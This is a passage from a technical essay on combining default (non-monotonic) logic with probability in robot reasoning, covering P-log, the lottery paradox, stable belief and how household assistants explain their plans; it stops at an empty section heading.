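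A prior from a non-monotonic program differs from an ordinary prior in that the program may withdraw it. Suppose the rules give a probability of 0.8 that a printer is in the laboratory and 0.2 that it is in the office. The robot then gets a blurred camera image that would have a probability of 0.2 if the printer were in the laboratory and 0.6 if it were in the office. Multiplying these by the prior gives 0.16 and 0.12, which normalise to 0.57 and 0.43. Somebody then reports that most printers have moved, and the rules now give 0.3 and 0.7. If the robot has stored only 0.57 and 0.43, those figures still include the old prior. If it has stored the 0.2 and 0.6 separately, it can multiply them by the new prior and normalise to get 0.125 and 0.875.

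Sridharan and colleagues store the evidence separately for this reason. Their method can still count an observation twice, because the robot adds confident conclusions to its knowledge base, and these conclusions then affect the next prior. They admit this is strictly incorrect by Bayes' rule, but keep it because it made the robot faster and more accurate in their experiments.

### P-log and the malfunctioning robot

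The other way is to write the probabilities into the logic program. Baral, Gelfond and Rushton (2008), in *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets*, introduce a language called P-log that does this. Its rules are ordinary ASP rules, and each answer set is a *possible world*. The designer can declare that a property takes its value at random, and can give probabilities for some of the values. The other values share the remaining probability equally, by what Baral and colleagues call the principle of indifference.

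One of their examples is a robot that can enter any of three rooms, r0, r1 and r2. It normally gets where it is going, but a malfunction may send it into any room whose door is open. Slightly simplified, the program is:

```
(1) in = R ← go_in(R), not ab.
(2) ab ← break.
(3) random(in : {X : open(X)}) ← go_in(R), break.
(4) open(R) ← not ¬open(R).
(5) pr(in = R | go_in(R), break) = 1/2.
```

Rule 1 is a default, and rule 2 is an exception to it. Under rule 3, a robot that malfunctions ends up in one of the open rooms at random, and under rule 4, doors are open by default. Line 5 adds the only number, a probability of 1/2 that a malfunctioning robot still reaches the right room.

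1. The robot sets off for r0, and nothing is known about a malfunction. Rule 1 applies, there is one possible world, and the robot is in r0 with probability 1.
2. Somebody adds the fact "break". Rule 2 now blocks rule 1, and rule 3 produces three possible worlds, one for each room. Line 5 gives r0 a probability of 1/2. The other rooms share the rest, so each gets 1/4.
3. Somebody adds that the door of r2 is closed. The world with the robot in r2 disappears, and r0 and r1 have a probability of 1/2 each.

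In step 2 the degree of belief in r0 falls from 1 to 1/2. Bayes' rule cannot produce this change, because it never lowers a probability of 1 and cannot condition on "break", which had a probability of 0. A statistician would have to build a new model, whereas in P-log the designer adds one fact and the program produces the new model. Baral and colleagues call this probabilistic non-monotonicity.

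Suppose the robot sets off for r1 and finds itself somewhere else, but nobody has reported a malfunction. The program then has no possible world. A consistency-restoring rule for "break", of the kind REBA uses, would let the solver assume a malfunction. The observation excludes r1, so r0 and r2 would each have probability 1/2.

### Where the number has to go

P-log does not solve the problem of the slow library by itself. If the textbook's location follows the pattern of rule 1, with the main library as the default and a random choice only after an exception, then the degree of belief in the main library is 1 until something goes wrong. The ratio rule would send the robot there first, however long the search took. When costs matter, the designer has to make the location random from the start:

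```
random(loc).
pr(loc = main_library) = 0.58.
pr(loc = aux_library)  = 0.30.
```

The office and the kitchen get 0.06 each, half of the remaining 0.12. Both values are wrong, but the order by probability per minute is still the auxiliary library followed by the main library, and the best plan is among those the rule allows, so two numbers were enough.

Baral and colleagues also give an example of a search problem. A squirrel is 80 per cent sure that it buried its acorns in patch 1 rather than patch 2, and each day it searches the right patch, it has a 20 per cent chance of finding them. After one day without success in patch 1, the probability in P-log that the acorns are there falls to 0.762. Baral and colleagues say only that the squirrel will change its strategy after a number of failures. By Black's rule, if searching takes the same effort in either patch, it should search patch 1 for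 seven days and patch 2 on the eighth.

Probabilities can also be assigned to exceptions. *A Probabilistic Extension of Action Language BC+* (2018) describes a robot that moves a book between two rooms. The robot fails to enter a room with a probability of 0.1, fails to pick up the book with 0.3 and drops it with 0.2. Each failure is an abnormality that blocks the usual effect of an action. If each can happen once and they are independent, moving the book succeeds with a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about one in two. REBA's logician would not account for this risk, because it assumes that every action succeeds. *iCORPP* (2020) combines the two ways of adding numbers by using P-log to compute probabilities for the possible worlds and an MDP (a POMDP whose states the robot can see) or a POMDP to plan the actions.

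### Recent systems

P-log's principle of indifference can assign probabilities that the designer's knowledge doesn't support. When the robot malfunctions, nothing in the example suggests that r1 and r2 are equally likely. The *credal semantics*, which Azzolini and colleagues use, doesn't specify how the probability is divided between them. Independent random facts determine a set of worlds, each of which may have several answer sets. The lower probability of a statement is the total probability of the worlds in which it holds in every answer set, and the upper probability is the total for those in which it holds in at least one. The malfunctioning robot would be in r1 with a probability between 0 and 1/2.

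Their 2026 system adds weak constraints, so that only the best answer sets in each world count. If a designer adds a mild preference for r1 over r2, for example because r1 is nearer, the world in which the robot goes astray has a single best answer set, and the probability of r1 becomes exactly 1/2. The same program can therefore use priorities to choose among answer sets within a world and probabilities to weigh the worlds.

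*Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues, 2024) adds actions and rewards to such programs. It illustrates rewards with a program in an existing language, DTProbLog, that offers two actions. The first has a reward of −3 and succeeds with a probability of 0.1, the second has a reward of −2 and succeeds with a probability of 0.7, and success has a reward of 4. The expected values are −2.6 for the first action, 0.8 for the second, −2.08 for both and 0 for neither. Ranking the actions by reliability would also put the second first, but it would not show that doing nothing is better than trying both.

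When the probabilities are intervals, the expected rewards are too, and their system returns one strategy with the best lower bound and one with the best upper bound. Suppose we know only that the staircase door is open at most two times in 1,000. Driving fast then has an expected reward between −5 and +1 minutes, and slowing down has an expected reward of 0. Slowing down has the better lower bound and is presumably the strategy to follow near stairs.

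Other researchers have connected these languages to existing tools. *LPMLN, Weak Constraints, and P-log* (2025) translates P-log into a language of weighted rules, and then into weak constraints, so that an ordinary ASP solver can find the most probable possible world. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) uses the solver Clingo to connect probabilistic logic programs with Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others.

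The main difficulty is the number of possible worlds, which doubles with every independent random fact, much as the states of a POMDP multiply with every property. Solvers avoid listing all the worlds where they can, but Baral and colleagues report that their prototype worked well on programs with a large logical part and comparatively few random properties. A program for finding the textbook would therefore treat only its location as random and keep the rules about doors, loans and what the robot can carry as ordinary rules and defaults.

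## The lottery: why many safe conclusions can make an unsafe one

Once a program has applied a default, it treats the conclusion as true and combines it freely with its other conclusions. In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed what can go wrong when an agent does this with statements that are only very probable. Take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. The following three premises then cannot all be kept:

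- An agent may believe a statement if its probability is high enough, for example above 0.99.
- An agent that believes two statements may also believe that both are true.
- An agent should not believe a contradiction.

The first premise allows the agent to believe of each ticket that it will lose. The second allows it to believe that all 1,000 will lose. But the agent knows that one ticket will win, so its beliefs contradict each other. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) points out that raising the threshold does not help, because the same problem arises with a larger lottery.

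### Twenty books

The same risk exists without a contradiction. Suppose a robot has to collect twenty books for a course, and each book has an independent 0.95 probability of being in the library. The probability that all twenty are there is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. A program with the default that books are in the library has one answer set, in which all twenty are there. A robot that relies on this answer set to plan a single trip will fail nearly two times in three, even though each of its twenty beliefs is very likely to be true.

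Two books can be enough to make a combined conclusion more likely false than true. REBA's defaults put both in the main library. If each book has the textbook's 0.58 probability of being there, and their locations are independent, the probability that both are there is 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.34.

Now suppose somebody reports that at least one of the twenty books is missing, without saying which. Reiter's logic then gives twenty extensions, each with a different book missing, so a cautious agent no longer believes that any particular book is in the library. By Bayes' rule, however, the report lowers the probability that a given book is there only from 0.95 to about 0.92, so the agent, which believed too much before the report, now believes too little.

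### What REBA treats as certain

In REBA, the statistician's conclusions become facts for the logician once their probability is above about 0.9. Sridharan and colleagues give a formula for the probability that at least one of n such commitments is wrong:

1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th statement when the robot commits to it, conditional on any earlier commitment it depends on. With ten commitments at 0.9, the probability that the logician is relying on at least one false statement is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. The statistician may stop acting once its belief in a state reaches about 0.8, and ten commitments at that level would raise the probability to 0.89. With ten at 0.99, it is about 0.10.

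A threshold can be reasonable for a single decision. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) argues that if the stakes never exceed 10 to 1, an agent that assigns a statement a probability above 0.9 behaves just as it would if the probability were 1. But if a plan needs ten statements to be true, the threshold has to apply to the probability that all ten are true.

The formula can also understate the risk, as in the search for the textbook. After one failed search, the probability that the book was in the main library was about 0.12, so the robot had to look again. If we treat the two searches as independent, a second failure lowers that probability to about 0.014, and the robot commits to "not in the main library". Suppose the robot then searches the auxiliary library and the office twice each and finds nothing. Each of the three commitments has a probability above 0.95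 when the robot makes it, and the formula puts the probability of an error at only about 0.08. The logician concludes that the book is in the kitchen.

Applying Bayes' rule to all six failed searches gives the kitchen a probability of only 0.67. The main library is back at 0.19, the auxiliary library is at 0.10 and the office is at 0.03. Each failure elsewhere is evidence that the camera missed the book earlier. Bayes' rule accounts for this evidence, but the formula does not, because it uses each probability as it stood at the time of the commitment.

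Non-monotonic logic alone does not fix this, because REBA's logician withdraws defaults but not observations. The controller would also have to store the probabilities behind its old commitments and recheck them after each search.

### Defaults as probabilities close to 1

The philosopher Ernest Adams, and later Judea Pearl, gave defaults a probabilistic meaning that lets an agent safely join its conclusions into one. "Birds fly" then means that the probability that something flies, given that it is a bird, is as close to 1 as we like. A conclusion follows from a set of defaults if we can bring its probability as close to 1 as we like by making the defaults probable enough.

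The rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor hold under this reading, but some fail for a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and two statements each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true may be only 0.8, which violates the And rule. The probability of one given the other may be only 0.89, which violates Cautious Monotonicity.

To see how close to 1 is close enough, define the *uncertainty* of a statement as 1 minus its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the basic bound:

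uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises

In any valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

For the twenty books, the sum is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Adams and Levine state the general limit in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. If each premise has an uncertainty of ε and the conclusion needs all of them, the bound no longer guarantees anything at about 1/ε premises.

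The worst case occurs if the library always has exactly one of the twenty books out on loan, and each is out equally often. Then each book is there with a probability of 0.95, but all twenty are never there together, as in a lottery with twenty tickets and one winner. In the best case, the books leave only as a group, for instance when decorators empty the room, and the probability that all twenty are there is 0.95. Assuming independence gives the figure of 0.36, which lies between these extremes.

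The bound is useful for choosing a threshold because it holds whether or not the errors are independent. A designer who wants at most a one in ten chance of an error among ten commitments should require a probability of 0.99 for each. To be 95 per cent sure of all twenty books, the robot would need a probability of 0.9975 for each.

Another remedy is to draw conclusions that do not need every premise to be true. In an example from Adams and Levine, 629 of 1,000 people tell a telephone interviewer that they are Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats would be unsafe, since a few answers are probably wrong, but "at least 600" seems reasonable. Similarly, the robot could conclude that at least 17 of the twenty books are in the library. The probability of this is about 0.98 if the books are independent, and at least 0.75 even if they are not. The conclusion is false only if at least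 four books are missing, so each book's uncertainty counts for only a quarter (20 × 0.05 / 4 = 0.25). A plan that tolerates three missing books is much safer than one that needs all twenty.

In *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning*, Poole takes seriously a drawback of the near-1 reading, which is that it allows only a vanishingly small proportion of exceptions, and far more birds than that cannot fly. The reading also excludes the lottery. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, at least one ticket has a probability of 0.001 or more of winning, so the defaults "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on cannot all have probabilities arbitrarily close to 1.

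### Big-stepped probabilities

Another way to connect defaults with probabilities uses ordinary numbers. *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases* (Benferhat, Dubois and Prade, 1999) interprets defaults using *big-stepped* probabilities. "If a, normally b" now means only that b is more probable than not, given a. But every possibility must have a probability above 0, no two can be equally probable, and each must be more probable than all the less probable ones together.

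The four textbook probabilities from the previous case fit this pattern (0.58 > 0.42, 0.30 > 0.12 and 0.10 > 0.02). They also reproduce REBA's ranked list exactly.

| Rooms ruled out | First room left on the list | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | main library | 0.58 |
| main library | auxiliary library | 0.30 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71 |
| main library, auxiliary library | office | 0.10 / 0.12 ≈ 0.83 |
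| main library, auxiliary library, office | kitchen | 1 |

The same holds if the robot rules out rooms in any other order, because the highest-ranked remaining room is always more probable than the others combined. The probabilities 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 give the same ranking but fail the test. With these probabilities, an agent that believed whatever was more probable than not would believe the book was *not* in the main library.

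A successful test guarantees only a probability above one half, and the robot's first guess is still wrong 42 per cent of the time.

Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013) prove in *Comparative Uncertainty, Belief Functions and Accepted Beliefs* that an agent needs this kind of big-stepped distribution if it believes whatever is more probable than its negation and wants to join its beliefs freely, both now and after any new information. The only exception is that the two least probable possibilities may tie.

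A fair lottery is the opposite case. All the tickets are equally probable, so each is less likely to win than the others combined. The agent therefore believes that each ticket will lose, and when it joins these beliefs, they contradict the fact that one ticket will win. The strict definition matters here because a fair lottery would satisfy the looser one in *A Unified framework for order-of-magnitude confidence relations* (2012), which allows ties.

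With big steps, each possibility has to take more than half of the remaining probability, so in a building with twenty rooms the last room would have less than one chance in 500,000. The property can also fail for two books together when it holds for each one. The most probable arrangement of two independent textbooks, with both in the main library, has a probability of only 0.34, which is less than that of the other arrangements combined. REBA's list therefore matches the probabilities when the robot looks for one book but not when it draws a conclusion about two.

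### Keeping the conclusions separate

Kyburg himself gave up the second premise, so an agent may believe each of several statements without believing that they are all true. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* adds that, to use an argument with several premises, the agent must be willing to accept their conjunction as well as each premise. The robot can then rely on any one of the twenty books being in the library when somebody asks for it. Before it plans a trip for all twenty, it has to check the probability that all of them are there, which is too low at 0.36.

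An agent that works this way can still reason from one belief at a time, because whatever follows from a single belief is at least as probable as that belief and so also passes the threshold (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2025, *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*).

This seems the right diagnosis, but it is hard for a planner to apply. Nearly every plan relies on several beliefs, such as where the book is, whether the door is open and whether the gripper works. To check them together, the robot needs their probabilities and some idea of how they depend on each other, which defaults were supposed to make unnecessary. An ordinary ASP solver cannot do this check, because an answer set is by definition one joined set of beliefs.

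The agent could instead consider the tickets one at a time, accepting each conclusion given what it has already accepted, much as Reiter's logic applies defaults. *Probabilistic Acceptance* describes the result for a classical lottery. The agent believes that every ticket except the last will lose, and is therefore sure that the last will win. Its beliefs are consistent and it can plan with them, but which ticket it believes will win depends on the order in which it happened to consider them.

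### Blocking the defaults

Poole found that the paradox also arises in default reasoning, without any probabilities. He noticed it when his program Theorist failed to draw conclusions he expected. Suppose a knowledge base lists every kind of bird, and almost every kind is exceptional in some way. Emus do not fly, hummingbirds are unusually small, and sandpipers nest on the ground. Given that Tweety is a bird, the program assumes that Tweety is normal in all these respects, so it rules out one kind after another until only canaries are left.

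Then somebody adds that canaries are exceptional because of their bright colour. Now no kind of bird is normal in every respect, so the defaults contradict each other. Tweety does not fly in one of the resulting extensions, so a cautious agent can no longer conclude that it flies, even though colour has nothing to do with flying.

Poole proves that no system of default reasoning can have all four of these properties:

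- If "birds fly" is a default and the system knows only that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies.
- If it draws two conclusions, it also concludes that both are true.
- It can express "at least one of these is true", and it accepts any defaults that do not directly conflict.
- It never concludes anything it knows to be false.

Circumscription and cautious agents lack the first property. Many probabilistic systems lack the second, as do agents that accept whatever holds in at least one extension. Poole leans towards giving up the second property and comparing arguments instead. The argument that Tweety flies is short and direct, while the argument that it does not has to rule out all the other kinds of bird.

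The philosopher John Pollock chose to block the conclusions. In his system, equally good conclusions that cannot all be true defeat each other, and the agent accepts none of them. *The Collapse of Collective Defeat* (1992) observes that Pollock added this rule specifically to avoid the lottery paradox. Doerpmund argues in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (1997) that Pollock's theory still fails on the lottery, for the same reason as the logics Poole examined.

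Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, tries to limit the problem by treating the lottery differently from similar cases, such as the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes every statement in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. The twenty independent books are closer to the preface. If nineteen are in the library, the probability that the twentieth is there is still 0.95, whereas if 999 lottery tickets lose, the last one must win.

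Blocking is sometimes right. In another of Poole's examples, we remember seeing Matt with a broken arm but have forgotten which arm it was, so we should not assume that his left arm is usable, or that his right arm is. This is in effect a lottery with two tickets. With many tickets, blocking looks far too cautious. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* argues that people who buy a lottery ticket should assume they will not win and carry on with their lives. The defaults have the same form in both cases, but they do not record the probability of being right, which is 0.5 for each of Matt's arms and 0.999 for each ticket in the larger lottery.

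Blocking may make a robot stop planning when it has little reason to stop. After the report that one of the twenty books is missing, the robot would have no belief about where any of them is, and so no plan for fetching even one.

Poole points out that the problem disappears if defaults are conventions about what people have to report. If the library staff have agreed to report every book they move, anyone who says only that "one of the books is missing" breaks the agreement, and the robot should ask which one. This solution takes little effort when there is somebody to ask.

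### Accepting only stable beliefs

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb keeps the second and third premises but weakens the first, so that a high probability is necessary for belief but not sufficient. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains that an agent's strongest belief, the conjunction of everything it believes, should also be resilient to new information. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* defines a statement X as *stable* for a threshold r if P(X | Y) > r for every statement Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above 0. The agent then believes X and everything that follows from it.

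When r is one half, there is a simple test. The least probable possibility that X allows must be more probable than everything X excludes. For the textbook, three statements pass without being certain:

| Strongest belief | Probability | Least probable room allowed | Everything excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book is in the main library | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| The book is in one of the two libraries | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
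| The book is not in the kitchen | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A designer can choose among these three sets according to how cautious the robot should be. With any of them, the robot can join its beliefs without checking further probabilities. Flaminio and colleagues' test for whether a threshold produces consistent, joinable beliefs gives the same three sets. Other thresholds can fail. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot would believe that the book is in the main library or the office (0.68) and that it is in one of the two libraries (0.88). Together these beliefs imply that the book is in the main library, but the probability of that is only 0.58.

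In a fair lottery, the agent believes only what is certain, that one of the tickets will win. This avoids the paradox, but it can leave the agent with very few beliefs. Apart from certainties, its only stable belief about the twenty books is that at least one is in the library. To believe that at least two are there, the agent would have to exclude the twenty arrangements with exactly one book present, as well as the one with none. An arrangement with two books present is only 19 times as probable as an arrangement with one, so it does not outweigh all twenty.

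*Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life, and this example supports that. An agent can't base a plan to fetch a particular book on the belief that at least one of the books is in the library.

The agent can recover more beliefs by considering fewer possibilities at once. If it considers only whether one particular book is in the library, the two possibilities have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and "in the library" is stable. REBA's controller already leaves out objects that do not matter for the current action, so the robot could accept each book's location on a separate errand. But its beliefs would then depend on the task. It would answer that any one of the twenty books is in the library if asked about that book alone, but it would have to answer that it does not know if asked whether all twenty are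 there.

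## The household assistant: explaining a conclusion and taking it back

*Collaborate and explain on-the-fly* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2026) describes an assistant that, unlike REBA's robot, works with others and has to answer questions about why it acted as it did. It does household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home, with a human and sometimes other AI agents, none of whom it has worked with before. They all receive the same task, such as preparing breakfast, and observe the same state of the home. They do not communicate while they work, so the assistant has to predict what the others will do.

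Its design extends REBA's, again using a CR-Prolog program and zooming, since a home with one human and one assistant has about 10^25 possible states. It adds a model of each teammate, made of short decision trees that each predict whether the teammate will take one action. The first version of this model was learned from only 1,000 examples, and its predictions are right 85 per cent of the time. The program treats each predicted action as an event that will happen and plans around it. A language model also suggests which task is likely to come next, so the assistant can prepare for it.

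The human in these trials was simulated by another ASP program, with its own preferences and some random failures. Over 100 daily routines, the simulated human and one assistant needed on average 26.8 steps and 361 seconds. They needed 1.1 times as many steps without the predictions about the human, 1.3 times as many without the guess about the next task, and 1.4 times as many without either. In one routine the team took 34 steps instead of 28 because the assistant kept going for the same cupcake and cutlets as the human. Adding a second assistant reduced the steps to 0.8 times the one-assistant average, and adding a third reduced them to 0.7 times, while the time to compute a plan stayed at about half a second.

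The predictions are useful, but about one in seven is wrong, so the assistant often has to drop a belief and then explain a plan that differs from its original one.

### Four kinds of question

The assistant finds its answers in the rules of its program and in the answer set that contains its plan.

- *Why did you do that?* It looks at the action that came next in the plan, finds the rules that could have forbidden that next action, and reports the obstacle that the questioned action removed. If the questioned action was the last one, it cites the goal.
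- *Why did you not do something else?* It looks for a rule that forbids the alternative and whose conditions held at the time. If it finds none, it checks whether the alternative lacked something it needed in order to have an effect.
- *Why did you believe that?* It looks for a rule that concludes the belief and whose conditions held. It can then ask the same question about each condition, which produces a tree of beliefs.
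- *What if somebody did something else?* It simulates the home from the latest observation up to the step in question, using the decision trees to predict its teammates. It then substitutes the hypothetical action and reports the result.

*Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, a companion paper by Dodampegama and Sridharan, gives these procedures in pseudocode and adds a last resort for "why not" questions. If no rule ruled out the alternative, the assistant adds it to its plan and compares the costs of the two plans. If the plan with the alternative has a higher cost, the assistant gives that as the reason for not choosing it.

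### The bread slice, step by step

In one example, the assistant has a breakfast plan of 23 steps. It has carried out the first, finding the bread slice, when somebody asks why. The rule that matters says that agent A cannot grab object O at step T if it has not found it:

```
¬occurs(grab(A, O), T) ← ¬holds(found(A, O), T).
```

1. Finding the bread is not the last action of the plan, so the assistant looks at the next one, which is to grab the bread in step 2.
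2. It searches the program for rules that conclude that an agent does not grab something, and finds the rule above.
3. It checks the rule's condition against the answer set. At step 1 the assistant had not found the bread, so the condition held and the rule ruled out grabbing it.
4. At step 2 the answer set contains "found" for the bread. The value has changed, so finding the bread removed the obstacle.
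5. A template turns this into a sentence. The assistant answers that it had not found the bread yet and wanted to grab it in step 2.

The questioner then asks why it did not find the water glass instead. The assistant answers that it expected the human to do that. Here it uses a rule that an agent does not look for an object a teammate has already found, and the prediction about the human supplies the condition. (Both papers print this rule with an extra negation sign, which would forbid the assistant from looking for anything its teammate had *not* found. Anyone who copies the rule should remove the sign.)

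In a variant of the example, the human takes the bread first, which the assistant had not predicted. The assistant makes a new plan that starts with the cutlets. When asked why it did not grab the bread, it answers, "Because the human was holding the bread slice." The program's rules stay the same, but a new observation replaces the wrong prediction, and both the plan and the explanation come from the new answer set. The assistant therefore needs no separate method for correcting its explanations, as long as it computes them afresh for each question.

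### How the explanations scored

To test the explanations, Dodampegama and Sridharan chose ten of the 100 routines at random, saved their answer sets and asked 32 questions about them. They compared the facts the assistant retrieved for each answer with the facts the answer should have contained. *Precision* is the share of retrieved facts that belonged in the answer, and *recall* is the share of the expected facts that the assistant retrieved.

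| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Why did you not do something else? | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Why did you believe that? | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| What if? | 1.00 | 0.78 |

These are good scores, although the 32 questions included only about eight of each kind. The answers to "what if" questions contained nothing wrong but left out about a fifth of what they should have included. The test compared the answers with the program's own answer sets, so it measures whether the assistant reports its reasons correctly, not whether they were true of the home. No person judged whether the answers were helpful.

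### A proof as the explanation

The assistant reconstructs its reasons after it has planned. The reasoner s(CASP), another system for answer set programming, starts from a question and works backwards through the rules it needs, so it can produce a proof of each answer, called a *justification tree*. Tudor, Arias and Gupta (2025), in *VECSR*, use it to plan for an agent in the same simulated home. One of their examples is the default that things one can grab are normally movable:

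```
movable(X) :- grabbable(X), not -movable(X).
```

In this notation, ":-" is the arrow and "-" is classical negation. A proof that a bowl is movable needs two branches. One is the fact that the bowl is grabbable, and the other is the absence of any reason to believe that it is not movable. If somebody glues the bowl to the shelf and the designer adds "-movable(bowl)", the second branch fails, and the conclusion disappears together with its justification.

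A proof of this kind is closer to the actual reasoning than a reconstruction, because it contains the rules that produced the conclusion. But it can include only what is in the program, and Tudor and colleagues had to remove a lot to make the program fast enough. With the full description of the home, nearly 3,000 lines of facts, the simplest of ten test tasks took over three minutes, and five did not finish within ten minutes. After pruning, the average was 2.74 seconds. The most effective pruning step selects the objects for a task, such as the book the agent will read, and discards the facts about the others. The agent can then justify its plan for that book, but it lacks the facts to explain why it did not choose another.

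The agent completed 39 of 55 new tasks without any new rules. Most of the others needed actions nobody had described yet, such as opening a door. Tudor and colleagues count every finished plan as correct by definition, because the planner accepts a plan only if it reaches the specified final state. They recommend the justification trees for finding and correcting errors, but did not test them with users.

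### Typical and atypical runs

A robot can also explain an event by comparing it with what usually happens. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) recorded 18 runs in which a robot and a person inspected a tray of 12 metal computer-drive cases. For each run, the researchers noted the number of inspections, the total time and the number of times the robot was uncertain about its inspection and left a case to the person.

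The robot works out what is typical from these records. For each of the three properties, it finds the shortest range that contains at least 68 per cent of the runs, here 13 of the 18. A run is typical if all three of its values fall within these ranges. In one comparison, a typical run took 28.20 units of time for 12 inspections with no doubts, and an atypical one took 40.35 units for 18 inspections with three doubts.

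"Typical" is therefore a rather strict claim about frequency. If the three properties were independent, only about seven of the 18 runs would be typical, for the same reason that twenty books are unlikely to all be in the library at the same time. The explanation also leaves out the cause of the doubts. The researchers had varied how confident the robot had to be before it trusted its own inspection, and this setting would explain the doubts better than the fact that having three is unusual.

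The robot first generates an explanation directly from its knowledge base, and the result is hard to read. At the most detailed level, these explanations averaged 1,789 words. A language model shortened this to 132 words and raised the score on a standard readability formula from 48 to 85. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues checked whether the meaning was preserved by comparing how often each word occurred in the two versions, and found an average similarity of 0.79. This check is weak because "Plan X is shorter than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is shorter than Plan X" contain the same words. In one of the 153 comparisons, the model produced 941 words that were less readable than the original. This work did not include a user study either.

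### Causes and probabilities

Research on how people explain things to each other supports the emphasis on causes. Miller (2017) reviews this research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and lists "probabilities probably don't matter" among his main findings, meaning that citing a probability or a statistical regularity explains less than citing a cause. A student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did. She wants to know what was wrong with her answers, or at least why the whole class did badly.

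Miller does not claim that people ignore probabilities altogether. In experiments by Tania Lombrozo, participants had to explain a patient's symptoms by either one disease or several. Without information about how common the diseases were, they chose the single disease. When Lombrozo told them that the combination was more likely, they still tended to choose the single disease, but less strongly, and the preference weakened again when she gave them the probability of the combination directly. People can therefore use probabilities to judge an explanation, particularly if somebody does the arithmetic for them, but they also favour simple explanations, perhaps more than they should.

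Miller also finds that people ask why one thing happened *instead of another*, and that when they do not name the alternative, it is often the normal case. This suits an agent with defaults, because its program already contains the normal case. Someone who finds the robot in the kitchen and asks what it is doing there probably wants to know why it is not in the main library, and the top default on the robot's list provides that alternative. The typical runs of Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues could also provide the alternative, but something else would have to supply the cause.

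### Explaining a Bayesian network

A probabilistic model can supply causes too, if its structure represents them. In a Bayesian network, each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables with arrows leading to it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that one can trace each variable's contribution to a result and calculate directly what would change without a given piece of evidence. In *BayesL*, Nicoletti (2025) offers a formal language for such what-if questions, because analysts otherwise rely on improvised queries and manual changes to the model.

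Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, turn the path from evidence to conclusion into sentences. In their main example, the question is whether a patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis has lung cancer. The explanation is that the X-ray makes it much more likely that she has either tuberculosis or cancer, and the absence of tuberculosis then makes cancer much more likely. A contrastive version starts with what one would usually infer from the X-ray alone, then explains what the absence of tuberculosis adds.

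Words such as "strongly" stand for ranges of change in a statement's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A change of more than 1 is "strongly", more than 0.5 "moderately" and more than 0.1 "weakly". The reader can follow how the evidence leads to the conclusion without seeing the numbers.

The explanation only approximates the network's calculation. Sevilla and colleagues tested the method on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables and found that the probabilities implied by the explanations differed from those of a standard algorithm by 0.07 to 0.14 on average. The two sets of probabilities ranked cases in nearly the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.92, but the explanations tended to overstate how strong each argument was. The method is also slow on large networks, and they recommend it for networks of about 20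 variables.

### Faithful and helpful

An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the reasons that actually produced the decision. The assistant's answers are faithful to its rules, since every fact in them comes from the program or the answer set. They are less faithful to the choice between plans. The assistant can explain why finding the bread was useful, but if a plan that started with the cutlets would have been just as short, there was no reason for finding the bread first, and the solver just returned one of the two plans.

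An explanation can also be incomplete, because when more than one rule supports a belief, the assistant picks only one to mention. Suppose it did not grab the bread, both because the human was holding it and because its own hands were full. If it mentions only the human, the questioner will expect it to take the bread as soon as the human puts it down. A designer can check for this by deleting the stated reason from the program and solving it again. If the decision stays the same, the explanation left out another reason.

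The answers about teammates need particular care. When the assistant predicts that the human will grab the water glass, it explains that the human wants to bring it to the table. Its decision trees use information such as the human's last two actions, position and current task, but they don't represent what the human wants. The explanation sounds natural, but it attributes a motive to the human that is only a guess based on behaviour.

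A faithful explanation can still be unhelpful. Miller describes a study in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in how correct and how complete they were. Explanations that were correct but incomplete were the least popular and led to the most requests for clarification. Explanations that were complete but partly incorrect gave people a better understanding of the system, although they trusted it less. If this carries over to a household, the assistant's "what if" answers, which have perfect precision but a recall of 0.78, are the ones most likely to frustrate people. But an explanation can also include too much. For example, the rule about grabbing also requires the bread to be an object that an agent can grab, a detail people don't need to hear.

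Of the four groups whose systems produce explanations, only Sevilla and colleagues asked people to judge the explanations. Participants found them significantly more useful for understanding the network than explanations from an earlier method. This is some evidence that people can follow probabilistic reasoning when it is explained in words. A harder test would be whether people who read the explanations notice when the system is wrong.

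### Three failed searches

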